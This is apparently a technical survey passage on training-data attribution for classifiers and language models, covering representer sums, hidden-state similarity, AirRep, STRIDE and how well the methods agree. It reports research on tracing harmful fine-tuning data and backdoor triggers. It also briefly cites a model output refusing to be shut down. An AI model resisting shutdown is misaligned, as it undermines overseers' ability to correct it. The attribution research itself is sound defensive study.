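Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many papers use tests that need less, such as the two class tests used to score DualDA. Both come from *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). The identical class test, which uses only the class of the highest-ranked training example, is meant as a minimal requirement. DualDA passed it automatically on networks whose features are never negative, as would a random choice among the examples with positive contributions. In the two-input network, both examples pass at (0, 1), although only one of them matters when removed.

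The identical subclass test is harder and uses a network trained on merged classes. If CIFAR-10 is merged into animals and vehicles, the training example chosen to explain a photograph of a cat should be another cat. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* describes it as nonsensical to explain that a cat is an animal because it resembles a frog.

Such an explanation could still be accurate. A network trained only to separate animals from vehicles may lose the difference between cats and frogs in its last layer, and a method that returns a frog for a cat would then describe the network correctly. The test favours explanations that people find sensible. It is also easier to pass than it looks. Yolcu gives a random method's score as 1 divided by the number of classes, or 10 percent if one counts CIFAR-10's ten original classes. But if the classes are merged in pairs and the signs of the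 contributions already restrict the choice to the right pair, a random choice within that pair succeeds half the time.

### Finding wrong labels

Finding flipped labels is another common test. Bae and colleagues note in the SOURCE paper that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to removal effects, and Park and colleagues warn that the results may depend too much on the details of the task.

With representer methods, sorting examples by their weight for their own label can amount to sorting them by loss, a problem that affected the label-flipping experiment of Yeh and colleagues. Sorting by each example's contribution to its own prediction multiplies this weight by the squared length of the feature vector, which can make the list worse for finding wrong labels. Suppose a network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1 and a correct label on an unusual photograph a probability of 0.6,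 so the errors are 0.9 and 0.4. If the photograph's feature vector is twice as long as the mislabelled example's, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 1.6, and the correctly labelled photograph comes first.

The three-example model shows that finding wrong labels and predicting the effects of removal can require different rankings. Suppose the label −1 at (0, 1) is a mistake. That example has the largest error, 0.75, so ranking by loss puts it first. But removing it changes its own output by 0.45, while removing the correctly labelled example at (1, 1) changes that example's output by 0.5. Ranking by the exact effect of removal would therefore put the correctly labelled example first.

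A fair test would therefore include ranking by loss as a baseline, as Tsai, Zhang and colleagues did for recommender systems. The improvement in recommendations after retraining is better evidence for their representer scores than the number of errors found.

Both rankings fail once a network has memorised the wrong labels in its training data, because the loss and its derivative are then close to zero. Removing a mislabelled example can still have a large effect, since the network would probably predict a different label without it. TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, which helps, but ranking by loss at the same checkpoints might work just as well.

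## Do representation-based explanations work for large language models?

A language model is a classifier that predicts the next token of a text, where the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (words and word fragments). Its last layer W has one row, W_y, for each token y. Its feature vector φ(x) is the final hidden state, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for the text x so far. The logit for token y is W_y·φ(x), so one can write it as the same sum over training examples as for an image classifier. But the sum has far more terms, and the usual way of training language models violates most of the conditions under which it holds.

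### Every training token is a term

During training, the model predicts a token at every position of every text, so each position is a training example with its own loss. Let xᵢ be the text before position i, tᵢ the token that actually follows, pᵢ(y) the probability that the model gives to token y there, and N the number of positions. At a stationary point with a squared penalty on W,

W_y·φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(y) φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), where αᵢ(y) = (1[tᵢ = y] − pᵢ(y))/(2λN)

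The term 1[tᵢ = y] is 1 if the next token is y and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks why a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". One training text begins with the same words and continues with "Canberra", to which the model gives a probability of 0.7. Leaving out the common factor 1/(2λN), the weight of this position for "Canberra" is 0.3. Another text begins the same way but continues with "Sydney". Its hidden state and predicted probabilities are the same because the preceding words are the same, but its weight for "Canberra" is −0.7. If seven such texts continue with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney", their contributions cancel. A repeated context adds to the sum for a token only if the model's probability for that token differs from the fraction of times it followed the context.

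The largest weights belong to tokens that were hard to predict. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001 after "We spent last summer in", that position has a weight of 0.999. It contributes more than the text that states the fact if its kernel value with the user's text is more than about 30 percent of the factual text's kernel value. Hidden states, unlike ReLU features, can also have negative inner products, so a text that continues with "Canberra" may lower the logit for "Canberra".

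### Conditions that ordinary training does not meet

Training usually stops before a stationary point. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on subsets of 1,000 texts. Two passes in batches of 32 take about 63 steps. At their learning rate of 0.00002, even a strong weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the last layer by only about 0.01 percent. Training therefore ends before the loss and the penalty reach the balance that produces the example weights, and W still comes mostly from pretraining on other texts. Longer training may not reach a stationary point either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the parameters of Llama2-7b kept changing after the training and validation losses had levelled off.

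The optimiser changes the sum even if the last layer does settle. AdamW divides the loss gradient in each entry of W by its own divisor, here s_yk for token y and feature k, and shrinks the entry separately. If the divisors hold steady and the two movements balance, the logit becomes

W_y·φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(y) Σₖ φₖ(xᵢ)φₖ(x)/s_yk

The weights have the same form as before, with the decay coefficient in place of 2λ, but the similarity is no longer the last-layer kernel. Features with smaller divisors count more, and each token y has its own similarity measure. Suppose the test text has features (1, 1), two training positions have features (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the divisors are 1 and 0.1. The last-layer kernel values are 2 and 1, but the sum uses 2 and 10. As in the path sums of Eichin and colleagues, the divisors depend on all the training examples, and the sum has no separate term for this effect.

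Some language models also use the same matrix, W, to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the logits. W then also affects the loss through the features, so its gradient contains a part that is not an error times a hidden state. At a stationary point, this part would remain as an extra term in the sum.

A user could avoid these problems by refitting the last layer with a squared penalty, as Yeh and colleagues did for image networks, but would then be explaining a copy of the model. The number of terms would also stay the same. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, prepared a training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens for their model, Steerling-8B. Storing 1,024 four-byte numbers for every token would take about 6 petabytes. They instead stored one vector for each of about 11 billion passages and compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes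 to 64, which gave an index of 808 gigabytes.

### Similarity without weights

People usually reduce each text to one vector and rank the training texts by how similar their vectors are to the test text's vector. Li and colleagues used the final layer's hidden state at the last token. One can instead average the hidden states over all positions. The inner product of two such averages equals the average kernel value over all pairs of positions, one from each text. This value is proportional to what the representer sum would be if every position had the same positive weight.

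Both versions keep the similarities and drop the example weights, so the score doesn't depend on which token the user wants explained or on how well the model predicted the training text. The score also can't distinguish training text that raised a token's logit from text that lowered it. For example, the positions before "Canberra" and "Sydney" have equal similarity to the user's question, although their contributions to the "Canberra" logit have opposite signs. Vectors for the complete texts would differ somewhat because they also reflect the city names, but the difference would not show which text raised the logit.

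Some users go further and take the vectors from a separate embedding model, such as GTE-Small, a network with 30 million parameters trained to find related texts. The similarities then do not depend on the language model, and would be the same even if it had never trained on those texts.

### Finding texts of the same kind

Hidden states group related texts very well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on several small datasets and compared hidden-state similarity with three gradient methods, two of which approximate influence functions. The table shows how often the highest-ranked training text was the same kind as the test text. A trigger is a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour.

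| Task | Llama2-7b: hidden states | Llama2-7b: best gradient method | Mistral-7b: hidden states | Mistral-7b: best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same emotion, out of five | 88.5% | 33.2% | 92.2% | 43.8% |
| Same grammatical task, out of ten | 100% | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Same type of arithmetic, out of ten | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Harmful text, 8 percent of the data | 97.7% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 21.2% |
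| Same trigger, out of five | 100% | 42.6% | 95.7% | 20.0% |

These are mostly same-class tests, which do not measure the effect of removing training texts. The harmful texts are a more interesting case because their joint effect is known. Llama2-7b complied with 0.48 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign texts alone, and with 90.48 percent after fine-tuning on a mixture that included 20 harmful texts. Hidden-state similarity almost always ranked one of those 20 texts first.

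However, it missed most of the others. When harmful texts made up 8 percent of the data, the 20 highest-ranked texts included about half of the harmful ones for Llama2-7b but only 16 percent, or about three, for Mistral-7b. A developer who deleted those 20 texts from Mistral's data would leave about 17 harmful ones, which might be enough to do the same damage.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the texts each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the models trained on the hidden-state selections did better than those trained on the gradient selections. This is better evidence of usefulness than the class labels, because it measures the result of training. But it tests the selection as a whole, and many different sets of similar texts might have worked equally well.

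Li and colleagues' explanation for the failure of influence functions is less convincing. Fine-tuning on benign texts and on harmful texts moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful texts changed the model's safety. They conclude that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour. But an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Approximation errors, which they also discuss, are a more likely cause.

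### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

The ranking of the methods reverses when the task is to predict the effect of retraining. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets. They computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results of this fine-tuning. LoGra in the table is an influence-function method that compresses gradients and scales them to equal length.

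| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| GTE-Small embeddings | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| LoGra, largest version | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

On three of the four datasets, hidden states and ordinary embeddings predicted almost nothing about the effect of training. Yet on Tulu, a mixture of 12 datasets, the training text that GTE-Small ranked highest came from the same source as the test text 76.6 percent of the time. So a method can recognise the kind of text well and still fail to predict the effect of training on it. SafeRLHF may be easier because its texts divide into safe and unsafe ones, so the number of each in a subset could be enough to predict much of the effect.

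AirRep, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, learns its similarity from measured effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of other data and recorded each model's loss on held-out texts. They then trained GTE-Small further, so that of two subsets, the one that had led to a lower loss on a text x would get the higher score. The score of a subset is

Σᵢ aᵢ(x) e(zᵢ)·e(x)

where e(z) is the embedding of a text z. The weights aᵢ(x) come from a softmax over the absolute values of the inner products, so the most similar and the most dissimilar texts in the subset count most.

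The formula resembles a representer sum, but its weights are always positive and depend on the test text and the other texts in the subset. Representer weights depend instead on the model's error on each training example. Training the embeddings produced most of the improvement, raising the average score from 0.077 to 0.198. Adding the weights raised it to 0.262.

Sun and colleagues used the same encoder, without retraining it, for Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it performed about as well as the best gradient methods. All these models therefore get identical explanations. AirRep predicts how models of this family tend to respond to fine-tuning data, but it contains no information about how one particular network arrived at its output. It also takes a lot of computation to set up. Sun and colleagues estimate that a version trained from scratch for a new task requires less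 total computation than LoGra only after processing about 475,000 texts.

### Simulating the effect of pretraining data

Training thousands of models on subsets of the data is infeasible for full-scale pretraining. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) instead uses small corrections to a finished model. For each subset k of the training data, it adds a learned correction B(h(x))aₖ to the logits, where h(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, B is a small network shared by all subsets, and aₖ is a matrix for subset k. Training makes the subset's own texts more probable, while penalties keep other predictions unchanged and encourage the subsets' effects to be additive.

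STRIDE measures how much each correction lowers the loss on a test text. It then assigns each training text a score so that the scores in each subset add up to that subset's effect. The largest setting had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million texts, so countless sets of scores fit. An ℓ1 penalty selects one in which most scores are zero. The paper calculates that 1,000 subsets are enough if about 50 texts influence each prediction. The short lists that STRIDE produces cannot confirm this assumption, because the penalty favours short lists whether or not the assumption is true.

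The losses used to train STRIDE's corrections depend only on the texts in the subsets and the frozen model's outputs. Dagli and colleagues confirm in their method section that STRIDE needs no retrained models, although their introduction describes the corrections as fitted to the results of actual retraining. STRIDE is therefore closer to refitting a last layer. If h(x) is the final hidden state and B is linear, each correction amounts to adding a matrix to W while the features stay fixed. The corrections can capture a text's effect on the features during pretraining only if a change to the logits happens to imitate that effect.

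To test the method, they trained four language models and measured datamodeling scores using 256 subsets of the pretraining data and 500 test texts. The table shows scores for the smallest and largest models, and running times for the largest, with the times for LoGra and AirRep extrapolated.

| Method | 286 million parameters | 1.38 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.069 | 0.074 | 24 |
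| GTE embeddings | 0.101 | 0.128 | 3 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.114 | 52 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | not feasible | 116 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.167 | 10 |

STRIDE has the highest scores, but a correlation of 0.17 is still weak, even if noise in retraining lowers all the figures. In fine-tuning, it beat AirRep on two of the four instruction datasets, but its average was slightly lower, at 0.249 against AirRep's 0.262.

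One STRIDE example shows why people should read individual results cautiously. OLMo-2-7B continued the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be shut down. STRIDE ranked a legal guide for contractors during a US government shutdown as the most influential text. The guide advises contractors to keep working, so it may have contributed to the answer. It is at least as plausible that the method responded to the word "shutdown", and only training the model without the guide could settle the question.

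### Copies of test questions

Dagli and colleagues used leaked test questions to separate text overlap from the effect of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with copies of mathematics problems. The models then solved 82 to 90 percent of the leaked problems without improving much on others. AirRep found the training copy for 89.8 percent of the leaked problems that a model had memorised and for 94.2 percent of those it had not memorised. It found the copies because the texts were identical, so finding one did not indicate that the model had memorised the problem.

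LoGra, which uses the model's gradients, placed 62.1 percent of the copies among its most extreme scores, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Counting a copy as found if either LoGra or STRIDE gave it an extreme score raised this to 74.2 percent. AirRep is thus better for detecting whether a question leaked. Showing whether the leak inflated a model's test score requires evidence from the model itself, such as its accuracy on leaked and new problems.

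### Do the methods agree with one another?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or word overlap. Rankings from gradients and from embedding models were almost uncorrelated. This pattern was similar across models and tasks, so it is unlikely to be specific to one setup.

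They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. Among the other pairs, only word overlap and embedding models predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy. They therefore advise against using a method that needs little compute to preselect documents for a compute-intensive method of a different kind.

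Gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well in this test, although their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. That is hard to accept, because a ranking is just the relative order of every pair of documents. If two rankings order 75 percent of pairs the same way, their Kendall correlation is 0.5.

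A likelier explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate coefficient for each test text. The coefficient can be negative, so a perfectly reversed ranking also counts as a perfect prediction. The two methods may agree on some test texts and reverse each other's order on others, and the correlations would then cancel out when averaged. A user who had only the ranking that takes less computation would then not know whether its order was reversed for a given text.

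Even perfect agreement between two rankings would not show that either is right. Schoenegger and Roth inspected the lists and found that word-overlap methods often matched documents because the documents shared an instruction template. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends. These topics are unrelated, but both kinds of text train abilities not directly related to solving tasks.

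### Which uses need removal effects?

Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B so that each logit is exactly a sum of contributions from concepts, such as "election law", plus a remainder. For training data, however, they only retrieve passages with similar representations, and under the heading "Similarity not causation" they state that they do not claim these passages influenced the model. They consider the retrieval meaningful if the similarities reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed if the retrieval vectors come from the encoder that makes the predictions.

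Their system doesn't have this guarantee because the index contains vectors from a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and they have to map Steerling's hidden states into that model's space before searching. When they tested the search with queries already in the index, the query passage itself appeared in the top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This figure measures the accuracy of the compressed search but doesn't test the mapping.

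They also suggest using retrieval to audit whether a model generalises from a company's fine-tuning data or relies on what it learned in pretraining. Similarity cannot settle this, because both datasets might contain passages close to the output, and the closest one could come from the dataset that made no difference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) directly addressed how training texts affect outputs, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. But influence estimates can differ greatly from the effect of leaving a text out of training.

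Similarity is enough for finding near copies, checking whether a claim appears in the training data, or collecting more examples of a known problem for a person to review. The person can judge each text directly, so a wrong result wastes only some time.

Choosing training data also seems to require little precision. Dagli and colleagues used several methods to select 1,000 texts for each of 66 FLAN tasks, then fine-tuned a model on each selection. Random selection scored an average of 43.0, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. LoGra scored 49.9, STRIDE and AirRep 49.7, and TF-IDF, which only compares weighted word counts, 49.5. Yet TF-IDF's datamodeling score on FLAN was just 0.025, compared with 0.211 for AirRep. Good selections are therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the effects of particular texts.

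A developer who wants to delete texts to change a model's behaviour, or to pay authors according to their effect on it, needs to know how removing the texts would change that behaviour. Similarity can suggest which texts to test. For fine-tuning data, it is often practical to delete the whole suspected group, repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, and compare the results. For pretraining data, repeating the run is rarely possible, and the available estimates of removal effects are still weak.

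Explaining why a particular model preferred "Canberra" to "Sydney" requires knowing how much each training position raised or lowered the two logits. Neither hidden-state similarity nor AirRep measures this, because both leave out the model's errors on its training tokens.
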